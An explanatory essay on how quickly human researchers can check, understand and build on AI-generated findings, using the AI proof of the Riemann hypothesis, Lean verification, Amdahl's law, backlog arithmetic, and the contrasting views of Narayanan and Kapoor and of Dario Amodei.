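# How quickly human researchers can absorb and act on findings made by AI

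## What it means to absorb a machine-generated finding

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers thin out along the number line. A day later, the organisations that maintain the software used to check the proof declared it correct. According to the Hindustan Times, Alpöge conceded in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

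AI systems now produce proofs, hypotheses, molecular designs and computer code in large quantities. A machine-generated finding is any result of this kind whose main content an AI system produced. To absorb a finding, people must notice it, check it, and understand it well enough to explain it and build on it. How long this takes affects how fast AI will change science, since a theorem or drug candidate that sits unread in a repository changes very little.

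Most of the clear examples come from mathematics, where software can establish whether a result is correct but not answer other questions about it. Medicine and materials science have nothing comparable, so researchers in those fields have to check results through experiments and trials.

### Noticing, checking, understanding, acting

A machine's output goes through four steps before it is used. The first is noticing, which requires someone competent to see the finding and decide that it deserves their time. The Erdős problems database, a public website of open mathematical questions, holds dozens of AI-generated proof submissions. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) thinks that many of them are likely correct, but no expert has vouched for a substantial number of them, and several submitters have said they are not qualified to do so.

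A verified finding is a claim that has been checked and found to hold. Experts can check a claim by reading, laboratories by repeating the experiment, and software by going through the logic.

Understanding is harder to define. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, split it into three abilities: people can explain the claim with its assumptions and limits, challenge it and reject it if necessary, and keep the skills to continue without the particular AI system that produced it. Tao has a rougher test, which is that authors should not publish a result, even a formally verified one, unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

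Understanding also comes in degrees. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem (any map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring regions share one) by having a computer check more cases than anyone could survey. Mathematicians then argued over whether the two had proved the theorem or merely shown it to be true. Heidari and Mohseni note that the community came to accept the proof partly because people had designed the overall strategy and could understand both it and the program that checked the cases.

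The last step is acting: prescribing the drug, making the material, using the theorem in the next proof.

People regularly skip steps, often with good reason. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one. Mathematicians went further and assumed the Riemann hypothesis in a large body of work, long before anyone had a proof to check. The steps can also come in an unusual order. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked specialists in formal proof to check one of his arguments by computer, because nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that it took half a year to confirm he was right. Scholze understood his argument before it was verified, whereas Alpöge had the verification first.

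For most of the history of mathematics, the only way to confirm a proof was to follow its reasoning, so, as *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) points out, whoever checked it came away understanding it. Software can check a proof that a person may be unable to follow, so a proof can now be verified without anyone understanding it. AlphaGeometry, an earlier AI system for Olympiad geometry, solved one school competition problem in more than a hundred deduction steps, many of which its developers called "extremely tedious to a human reader". Three days after Alpöge's announcement, the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote on his blog that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

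### What a Lean certificate covers

Lean, the software in Alpöge's case, is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs as code. A small core program, the kernel, checks each step against a handful of basic axioms and rejects any step that does not follow. The check is the same however the proof was produced, so a mathematician can trust the result without trusting the AI model that wrote it, even if the model tried thousands of bad arguments first.

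Machine checking can provide strong evidence that a proof is correct. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops the Lean language, ran Alpöge's roughly 17 million lines of code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof. According to the Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), all 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and several checkers that programmers had written separately from Lean's main kernel also accepted the code.

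Lean confirms that the code proves the statement written at the top of the file, but a person has to confirm that this statement expresses the intended problem. For the Riemann hypothesis, most of that work was already done. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had written a formal statement of it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so the Lean and Mathlib communities could compare Alpöge's theorem with the accepted definition. A more obscure result may have no accepted definition to compare against.

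The certificate also does not cover any prose that comes with the code. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, as a paper and a Lean version. A month later a team under Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the two do not correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, so the result probably holds. But anyone working through the paper has been studying a different argument from the one the software checked.

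A Lean file can also include axioms beyond the standard ones, and the kernel will accept whatever follows from them, so a reader has to look at the list. When the organisation Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's method on 29 November, an independent check found that the code compiled and relied on exactly three declared outside axioms. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* explains that somebody still had to confirm that those three matched the published theorems they stood for.

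The program that checks a proof can also have bugs. In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits presented a nonsensical "proof" that Lean accepted, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The bug responsible affected every stable version up to 4.33.1 and was later patched. Researchers run several kernels written in different programming languages because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

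Even if all of that is in order, the certificate doesn't explain why the theorem is true. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), which presents a theorem that the AI system AxiomProver proved and verified without human help, describes the practical difficulty of reading such a proof. Lean code is written for a type-checker, a program that tests whether each expression is well formed, so it spells out everything that a human author would shorten by relying on standard arguments and shared background. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026) predicts that physics will also have formally verified results whose content most physicists find hard to absorb.

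### The lag for one finding and the rate for many

Absorption lag is the time from the release of a finding until people understand it or use it. Those two end points can be far apart, by more than a century in the case of anaesthesia, so any figure for the lag needs to be given with its end point.

Absorption rate is the number of findings a research community can absorb in a given time. The lag alone does not determine it. If a hundred teams each spend a year on one finding, the lag is a year and the community absorbs a hundred findings a year. A single team that spends a week on each finding has a much shorter lag but absorbs only about 52 a year.

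Famous cases support only limited conclusions about other findings, because a celebrated proof attracts many people and its lag is probably close to the shortest a field can achieve. Dozens of people had independently compiled Alpöge's code within three days of its release, according to the Slovak news agency TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, while submissions to the Erdős database wait for one volunteer. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a more ordinary situation, in which a research group has more AI-generated solutions than its members can digest. The group proposes giving them to other researchers willing to do the work, because publishing them all as they stand would flood the literature with badly written papers.

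### A faster task and a faster project

A claim that AI makes research ten times faster may refer to a single task or to everything between the question and the usable answer. The speed-up factor is the old duration divided by the new one, and the two readings can give very different values. Amdahl's law, which goes back to the computer architect Gene Amdahl and his work on machines with several processors, connects them:

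overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the accelerated work, and s is the factor by which that work became faster. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before.

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: eight to find a proof and two for people to read it. If an AI system finds the proof 100 times faster, that step takes just over half a day. Reading still takes two weeks, so the project takes 2.08 weeks and is about 4.8 times faster overall. Reading is now the bottleneck, the step that limits the pace of the whole project. Even an infinitely fast system would make the project only 5 times faster, because the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the original time spent on the step that AI speeds up (here, 0.8).

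| Share of work accelerated (p) | That work 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

In the top row, making the machine ten times better has almost no effect. There is much more to gain from moving down the table, which means handing over more of the work or finding some way to shrink the part that people do.

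The formula is approximate because it assumes that the steps follow one another and that their shares stay fixed. If people can start reading the first half of a proof while the system works on the second, the steps overlap and the project ends sooner than the formula predicts. AI can also increase or reduce the human share. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026), drawing on Tao, notes that agents tend to write proofs much longer than a person would. If the reading in the example takes four weeks instead of two, the overall factor drops to about 2.5. If AI helps with the explaining and cuts the reading to one week, the factor rises to about 9.3.

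### When findings arrive faster than people absorb them

Amdahl's law follows one project from start to finish. Findings, though, keep coming, and Tao expects them to pile up at every stage: proofs faster than mathematicians can verify them, verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up readably, published proofs faster than the community can work them into the settled theory of the subject. If a findings arrive each month and people absorb c of them, with a larger than c, then after t months

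backlog = (a − c) × t

waiting time for a new arrival = backlog / c

If 100 findings arrive each month and researchers absorb 20, the backlog grows by 80 a month. After a year, 960 findings are waiting, and if they are handled in order, a new one will wait 48 months. Each further month of production adds four months to the wait, even though researchers are absorbing findings as fast as before. Doubling absorption to 40 a month would reduce the backlog after a year to 720 and cut the wait by more than half, to 18 months.

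The calculation assumes that both rates are constant, that people work through findings in order of arrival, and that every finding is worth absorbing. The last assumption is the weakest. If only one finding in five were worth absorbing and people could pick those out without effort, 20 worthwhile findings would arrive each month, people would absorb 20, and there would be no queue. But picking them out does take effort, since it is the noticing step again. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* therefore proposes that a research group's software help its members decide what deserves their attention. Researchers will not keep to the order of arrival either. An important finding may wait days and an unimportant one may wait forever, so 48 months is not a very good estimate for either.

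The rates in the example may not stay constant. Findings that share a method get easier to absorb once somebody has understood the first of them. But *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* warns against piling poorly understood papers on top of one another, which would make each later one harder to follow. Output may also keep growing, and Heidari and Mohseni observe that the share of verified findings that anyone understands will then fall. In the example, people have absorbed 240 of 1,200 findings, or 20%, by the end of the first year. If production then doubles and the rate of absorption does not change, the share falls to about 13% a year later.

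A forecaster who extrapolates only what AI systems can produce is in effect assuming that 1 − p is zero and the absorption rate is infinite. This may turn out to be right for some kinds of work, where one AI system can use another's finding with no person in between. Where people have to check a result but can use it without an explanation, as with lithium, the delay is the time it takes to check. Where people can't act on a finding until someone understands it, human reading speed limits progress however fast the machines become. Much of the disagreement about the pace of AI-driven science is over which of these situations will be most common.

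## The view that human understanding sets the pace

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI may widen the gap between how much research scientists publish and how much progress they make. They compare the push by AI companies and funders to speed up production to widening a highway when the traffic is waiting at a toll booth. They attribute much of the delay to the time researchers need to understand findings before building on them. That time does not shrink when output grows, so a large rise in output brings a much smaller rise in progress.

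The essay applies to science a position Narayanan and Kapoor had already set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, which treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of that work, AI methods, applications and adoption each move on their own timescale, and the transformative effects will take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design.

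They add that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their framework, because it predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. The AI proofs of 2026 therefore do not refute the view on their own. It would count against the view if researchers or AI systems started making rapid progress by building on findings that nobody understood.

### Research builds on what researchers understand

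Part of the evidence for this premise is a story told by the Fields medallist William Thurston. As a graduate student he worked on foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. He proved the field's most important theorems, and mathematicians began advising students to stay away because he was "cleaning it out". Thurston thought that plenty of approachable questions remained, and that neighbouring subjects would have advanced faster if people had stayed. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people left because newcomers found his papers hard to read, and because mathematicians earn credit by proving theorems, so understanding his brought little reward.

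An AI system that settles a field's best problems with long, unreadable proofs could drive people away for both reasons. But the evidence is one man's memory of one subject, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that pure mathematics may be an extreme case because understanding is its end goal. Weather forecasters mainly need the forecast to be right, and most sciences fall between pure mathematics and weather forecasting.

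For those sciences, Narayanan and Kapoor use an example from astronomy. The old model with the Earth at the centre predicted the planets' positions very well, because astronomers added another small circle, called an epicycle, whenever a prediction was wrong. The Sun-centred model was about as accurate and far simpler. Astronomers who cared only about accuracy would have had little reason to switch, but later work on why planets move as they do needed the simpler model. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI will produce the equivalent of epicycles in every field. They cite an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, who trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on 10 million planetary orbits. It predicted orbits very well without learning the law of gravity behind them. The experiment shows that a model can predict without a theory, but it doesn't rule out an AI system that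 could propose the better theory. Narayanan and Kapoor say "maybe" to that possibility, but only with radical changes to how researchers build models.

The management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal stated the premise more generally in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). A firm's absorptive capacity is its ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and use it. This ability depends on what the firm's people already know about related subjects, much of which they learn by doing their own research. A company without chemists, for example, gains little from a chemistry journal. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that leaves most of its research to machines would slowly get worse at using what the machines find. Cohen and Levinthal were writing about companies learning from other people's research, so this extension to AI is plausible but untested.

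Researchers who use AI might not notice that they understand less. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe four roles that scientists imagine for AI: an Oracle that digests the literature, a Surrogate that stands in for data, a Quant that analyses it and an Arbiter that judges the results. They warn that in each role AI can lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do. Scientists may also think they have explored every hypothesis when they have explored only those that can be tested with the tool. Science could then enter a phase "in which we produce more but understand less".

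There is very little direct evidence on whether scientists lose their grasp of their own research when they hand the writing to AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, points out that people who worry about this rely on expert opinion and studies of students, while those who are not worried cite productivity figures. None of this evidence directly measures how well working scientists understand their research.

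### Understanding takes years to build

The economist Benjamin Jones uses the term "burden of knowledge" for the growing amount that a newcomer to a field must learn. As a field accumulates results, its students need longer before they can contribute. They can study for more years, or they can learn a narrower subject and join a team whose members cover the rest. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Jones found signs of both among inventors, who were older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams than their predecessors.

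*And the great gears begin to turn* reports that scientists now make half of all pioneering contributions after the age of 40, whereas breakthroughs used to come from younger scientists. It also reports that the rate at which people with doctorates in science and engineering start companies has fallen by 38% in 20 years, partly because they now need large teams to make progress. Other trends may contribute to both figures. For example, an older scientific workforce would raise the average age of discovery even if scientists had no more to learn than before.

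Some of what a newcomer has to learn is not in any paper. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. In *The TEA Set* (1974) he reported that no laboratory succeeded from written sources alone. The successful ones had contact with people who had already built the laser, though even that did not guarantee success. Collins used the case to illustrate tacit knowledge, skill that people have but cannot fully write down. An AI system that learns mostly from text will have missed much of this knowledge, and its users cannot acquire it by reading the system's instructions faster.

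Still, none of this shows that the time needed to understand something is fixed. A good textbook lets a student learn in a term what took its author's generation decades to work out, and an AI tutor might do better. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could help people follow proofs and build tacit knowledge, but they doubt this will happen under present incentives, because universities reward solutions more than explanations. Ravi (2026) makes a similar point about funding, which goes mostly to generating and formally verifying results and much less to making them understandable. If they are right, understanding is slow partly because few people have tried to speed it up, and more investment could weaken this premise considerably.

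### More papers and roughly constant progress

The annual output of scientific papers rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, and research spending by the seven largest funders quadrupled between 2000 and 2021. By most measures progress has not kept up, a mismatch that Narayanan and Kapoor call the production-progress paradox. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, and they judged the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. Matt Clancy found that the share of each year's Nobel-winning discoveries that were less than 20 years old fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015, either because great discoveries have become rarer or because committees take longer to recognise them.

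These measures are rough proxies for progress. Another, from Park and colleagues, uses citation patterns to identify papers that displaced earlier work, and it does not class AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, as disruptive. But the measures mostly indicate that progress has slowed relative to the number of papers and researchers.

The best evidence that the growing number of papers caused the slowdown comes from Johan Chu and James Evans in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021). They examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that citations become more concentrated as a field grows. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of the citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it produced 100,000.

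Chu and Evans explain this by the limits of human attention. Readers who face too many new papers fall back on well-known ones, and authors tie their work to those papers so that others can place it. A new idea then struggles to collect enough readers to change the field. However, the study is observational, and search engines and citation habits changed while these fields were growing. Citations also measure researchers' attention, not progress.

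The rival explanation is that the easy discoveries have already been made. Bloom and colleagues found that progress per researcher has fallen in semiconductors, farming and medicine, as one would expect if problems keep getting harder. In that case science needs more research effort, which AI can supply cheaply, but if the problem is that readers are overloaded, the extra research adds to the overload. Narayanan and Kapoor favour the overload explanation, since new fields such as genetics and computer science keep providing easy problems. They also admit that researchers are far from agreeing on what causes the slowdown.

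The overload argument assumes that people do the reading, but an AI system could read every paper in a field and point researchers to good ones that have been neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that existing search tools such as Google Scholar seem to have done the opposite, sending readers to papers that were already famous. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that their essay is about AI much like the language models of July 2025, whereas the company leaders they were answering were making predictions about very different future systems. Google Scholar's effect on reading is weak evidence about what such systems would do.

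### The model of a biomedical project

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, put numbers on a single project. They collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either below 3 or very large, above 10 for physical work and above 50 for cognitive work. In one of the large ones, an AI agent wrote a Wikipedia-style article in 8 minutes, a job that takes human editors 10 to 40 hours. From this spread the team chose a factor of 2 for what current AI could deliver across a project. For advanced future systems they chose 100 for cognitive work and 25 for physical work. Their formula is Amdahl's law with the fixed part in months:

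total research time = compressible time / acceleration factor + non-compressible time

They apply it to a hypothetical 36-month project, about the length of a doctorate. Cognitive work takes 24 months and laboratory work 12, of which 3 are biological waiting time, such as the time cells need to grow.

With current AI: 24/2 + 9/2 + 3 = 19.5 months

With advanced AI: 24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months

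The advanced systems make the project 10 times faster, which raises the share of its time spent waiting for biological processes from 8% to 83%.

In the model, AI can compress all 24 cognitive months, including the time researchers spend working out what their results mean. The table below sets aside some of those months for human understanding and assumes that AI cannot compress them. Only the top row comes from Hebenstreit and colleagues. The other rows are illustrations that use their formula.

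| Cognitive months that AI cannot compress | Current AI (2x) | Advanced AI (100x and 25x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5 months (1.8x) | 3.6 months (10x) |
| 1 | 20.0 months (1.8x) | 4.6 months (7.8x) |
| 3 | 21.0 months (1.7x) | 6.6 months (5.5x) |
| 6 | 22.5 months (1.6x) | 9.5 months (3.8x) |

Three months is a plausible figure. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers how long each stage of a published project had taken them. On average, interpreting the results took about 6 months out of 72, the same share as 3 out of 36. The researchers disagreed about how much AI could shorten this stage. Five thought a hundredfold speed-up was too optimistic, two found it plausible and one thought it too low.

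With current AI, a fixed three months for understanding lengthens the project by only six weeks, which a trial of today's assistants could easily miss. With advanced AI, the same three months cuts the speed-up almost in half. So even if researchers using today's tools never seem to be waiting on their own understanding, that is weak evidence about what will happen with much better tools.

The same eight researchers rated 12 factors that might hold back acceleration even with very powerful AI. Two rated assimilation by the scientific community a moderate limit, four a major limit and two a crucial one. It was the only factor that all eight rated at least moderate. Biological time limits, input data and human accountability each received three "crucial" ratings, but other respondents rated them minor or insignificant.

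The paper's abstract says that all the experts identified the assimilation of new tools as a critical bottleneck. This overstates their answers, since two of them chose "moderate", and it describes a different problem from the one in the survey, which asked about the community's capacity to "absorb, verify, conceptually integrate, and build upon a vastly increased volume of findings". A laboratory can adopt a new tool in a month and still fall years behind on the findings the tool produces. The survey is therefore better evidence for the view in this section than the abstract suggests, though it sampled only eight people and asked them to assume a vast increase in findings. One respondent wrote that they "would not give a lot of weight" to their own predictions.

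A person can also expect slow progress mainly because of obstacles other than understanding. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026), Blekhman lists delays of 12 to 18 months to get a grant, many months to breed mice with the right genes, and years to recruit patients. Only one item on his list, the years it takes to train a scientist, is mainly about understanding. If the other delays account for most of the time, understanding findings faster would help biomedicine very little.

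### Specialisation and trust

The main objection to the whole view is that science has never depended on everyone understanding everything. No biologist today reads 500 times as many papers as a biologist did in 1900, because researchers have divided the work. A chemist uses a statistical test without being able to derive it, and a physician relies on a trial report without repeating the trial. The specialised inventors and larger teams that Jones describes are examples of the same adjustment. On this account, a community absorbs findings faster whenever more people take on narrower subjects, so its rate is not fixed by what one person can understand.

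The objection is right about the past, and it defeats any version of the view that rests on the limits of a single reader. But the number of people who have written a research paper has grown even faster than the number of papers, and each finding had at least one author who could normally explain it. When the chemist trusted the statistician, the statistician understood the test. AI systems, by contrast, can produce more findings without adding any people who can explain them. Specialisation can still help, but somebody has to become the specialist, and by the burden-of-knowledge argument that takes years.

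People may also find it harder to know what to trust. Campante, an economist, ran an experiment with readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. One group tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, while a control group looked only at real photographs. The readers who had struggled to spot the fakes trusted news less afterwards, including the Süddeutsche, yet they visited its site more and were more likely to keep their subscriptions. He expects a similar effect in research, with people placing a higher value on human experts who can tell whether work is right as AI produces more work that only looks expert. However, news photographs are very different from theorems, and higher demand for experts does not make them work faster. If he is right, research will more often have to wait for a fairly small number of experts.

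Campante also accepts the objection that people don't need to understand something if they can tell that it works. He says experts would then shift to testing, as in experimental physics or drug trials. This abandons much of the view that human understanding sets the pace, since people would be waiting for test results rather than an explanation.

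## The view that AI can make human researchers much faster

People who hold this view agree that research often waits for humans, but they think AI can shorten the wait. AI systems could pick out the findings that deserve a researcher's time, explain them at the researcher's level, check them, and talk people through physical work. Each kind of help removes only some of the human time, and the time that remains limits the gain.

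### Amodei's estimate for biology

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known prediction of this kind in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He guesses that AI could speed up the most important discoveries in biology at least tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. The 5 to 10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists. His definition of powerful AI, which he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*, includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

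Amodei starts with discoveries of tools and techniques such as CRISPR, the gene-editing method. He thinks that perhaps one discovery of this importance is made each year, and that together they drive more than half of biology's progress. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known about the natural CRISPR system in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Amodei concludes that smarter scientists could make hundreds more such discoveries. The history is only weak evidence for this, since CRISPR looks obvious in hindsight, and the same people may keep succeeding because early success brings them money and staff.

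Amodei accepts that intelligence can't replace everything. The limits he lists for biology are poor data, the speed of the physical world, the complexity of living things and, once a treatment reaches clinical trials, human constraints such as regulation. Because experiments take time and each round depends on the last, he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though both would be at least a hundredfold speed-up. A discovery that needs four rounds of animal experiments at six months each takes two years however clever the AI is, but laboratories could pursue thousands of such discoveries at once. AI could therefore raise the number of discoveries per year far more than it shortens the wait for any one of them.

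Under Amdahl's law, a single project can become ten times faster only if AI can speed up at least 90% of it. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the engineer Karthik Duraisamy guesses that pure mathematics meets this condition, but that in commercial aviation AI could address perhaps 30% of the bottleneck, which would limit the speedup to about 1.4 times. Biology probably falls between the two, so a tenfold increase in the number of discoveries is more plausible than projects finishing in a tenth of the time.

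Amodei does not list human understanding among his limits for biology. He imagines AI heading a laboratory and telling people which experiments to run, as a professor would tell graduate students. Part of his tenfold gain therefore comes from people doing less of the thinking, and a laboratory whose researchers had to understand each result before moving on would gain less.

Since 2024 Amodei has kept the estimate and said more about the obstacles. Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (2025) reports that at Davos in January 2025 he named the physical world and human institutions as the main obstacles to faster progress. A year later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that progress would be "extremely fast, but not instant", and that the drug approval process would become backed up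 as AI found more drugs. He also said he was slightly less sure about AI's progress on tasks that are hard to verify, such as making a discovery like CRISPR. His tenfold estimate depends on discoveries of that kind.

In July 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He blamed the limits of current systems, researchers' ability to use them, and the infrastructure around research. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* reports that he repeated the estimate a month later and said he expected early signs of progress within months. In a November video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, he said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past"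 in less than a decade.

Drug company executives disagreed. Kalinic, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, reports that Dave Ricks, who runs Eli Lilly, thought it unlikely because proof from randomised human trials takes so long. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said his company had tested about 50 AI companies on roughly 10,000 compounds and that none had produced a working drug on its own. Leiden's evidence concerns existing systems and may not apply to much better ones. Ricks's objection is harder to answer. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that trials of very effective drugs go faster, as they did for the COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months. He has since suggested that trials might take about a year. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, calls this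 reasoning flawed because a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier. Vaccine trials can also finish quickly in a pandemic because infections occur quickly, whereas even an excellent drug for a disease that develops over decades may need years to show its effect.

### Selecting what deserves attention

AI can save researchers time by filtering out candidates that lead nowhere. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (Nathan DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an imagined search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to cut them to 40. Researchers then choose six to make, only two of which fit the instrument schedule. They never have to look at the 9,960 filtered out, but they still have to choose among the 40 and study whatever works.

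Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical staff at the company would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, adds that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. This is a company's study of itself, and most of Anthropic's employees are not doing science, but scientists with as many agents would probably have the same problem.

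A filter can reduce the number of findings a researcher has to check, but it can also miss good ones and pass bad ones. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate findings are good, and a researcher needs a day to check each one. A filter passes 15 candidates, of which 8 are good.

Without the filter: 10 good findings / 100 days = 0.10 a day

With the filter: 8 good findings / 15 days = 0.53 a day

The researcher now gets 5.3 times as many good findings per day. But suppose each good finding also takes 10 days to understand.

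Without the filter: 10 / (100 + 100) = 0.050 a day

With the filter: 8 / (15 + 80) = 0.084 a day

The gain falls to 1.7 times. Understanding took half of the researcher's time before and now takes 84%, so the filter has moved the bottleneck from checking to understanding. Even a perfect filter, which passed only the 10 good findings, would raise the gain only to 1.8 times.

The example also assumes a very good filter, one that rejects 83 of the 90 bad candidates and only two good ones. Real filters for scientific hypotheses do not seem that good. DeBardeleben cites a test in which a score based on a model's confidence ranked hypotheses better than a language model did when asked to judge them, but the score was still far from reliable. The test used hypotheses that scientists had already published, so it provides little evidence about new ones.

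The loss of two findings may be more serious than it sounds, because a filter that learns from past successes could reject whatever looks least like those successes, including the most original work. DeBardeleben therefore recommends that laboratories reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of their research.

### Explaining it at the reader's level

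A good explanation could shorten the ten days. When a biologist reads a proof or a chemist reads someone else's code, they spend much of the time looking up definitions, reconstructing skipped steps and working out which parts matter. An AI system that knows what the reader already knows could do most of that. The reader would still have to work through the idea, try it on new cases and find out where it fails, which is a large part of understanding it.

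Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has worked on teaching people things that only machines have learned, including chess ideas from the program AlphaZero. In 2025 she and her colleagues proposed agentic interpretability, in which a language model talks with a person, gradually works out what that person understands, and uses this to help them understand the model. A written paper can't adjust to its reader in this way. Trials of AI tutoring give partial evidence of how much time such teaching saves.

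In the example, suppose explanations cut the time to understand a finding from ten days to five. Without a filter, the researcher gets 1.3 times as many good findings as before, because checking still takes 100 days. With the filter, the researcher gets 2.9 times as many. This is more than the two separate gains multiplied together (about 2.2), because each kind of help has a larger effect once the other has cut the time it doesn't affect.

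### Checking it

In mathematics, Lean can check a proof line by line, but a person still has to confirm that the theorem states the intended problem. The table adds instant checking to the example but leaves out the time this confirmation takes.

| Help from AI | Days checking | Days understanding | Good findings | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Filter | 15 | 80 | 8 | 1.7 |
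| Explanations | 100 | 50 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Filter and explanations | 15 | 40 | 8 | 2.9 |
| Instant checking | 0 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Instant checking and explanations | 0 | 50 | 10 | 4.0 |

Instant checking brings a larger gain than the 1.8 that a perfect filter would bring, because researchers would still have to check whatever the filter passes. Researchers who can check results instantly no longer need a filter to find the correct ones, only the interesting ones.

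The degree–diameter problem shows how fast a subject can move when results are easy to check. It asks for the largest network in which no point has more than a given number of links and every point can be reached from every other within a given number of steps. A computer can check any proposed network exactly. According to DeBardeleben, a public table of the best known networks for 126 versions of the problem recorded 192 replacements between January and 7 October 2026, across 80 versions. He cautions that older records are incomplete and that the timing does not prove AI was the cause. Anyone can also use a new network without knowing how it was found.

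Experimental sciences can automate part of their checking too. In a closed-loop laboratory, AI agents propose an experiment, run the instruments within approved limits, analyse the results and choose the next measurement. It could repeat an experiment overnight without a technician. This works best with standard samples and procedures, and helps much less with fieldwork or rare events. Automation also doesn't make cells grow faster, so automated replication reduces human work more than waiting time.

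### Directing people's hands

Until robots can do most laboratory work, people will have to do it, and AI could make them faster. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought, call this AI-directed human labour. Workers would wear phones or other sensors, and an AI system would watch them work and advise each of them in real time. It would also coordinate large projects and adjust the plans as work progressed.

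Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, and *The Industrial Explosion* in its forum version adds that it could happen within a few years. They combine three factors:

2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly 10

The first factor comes from studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The second comes from the gap between top firms and average ones. The third rests on the assumption that office workers take up manual jobs once AI can do their old ones.

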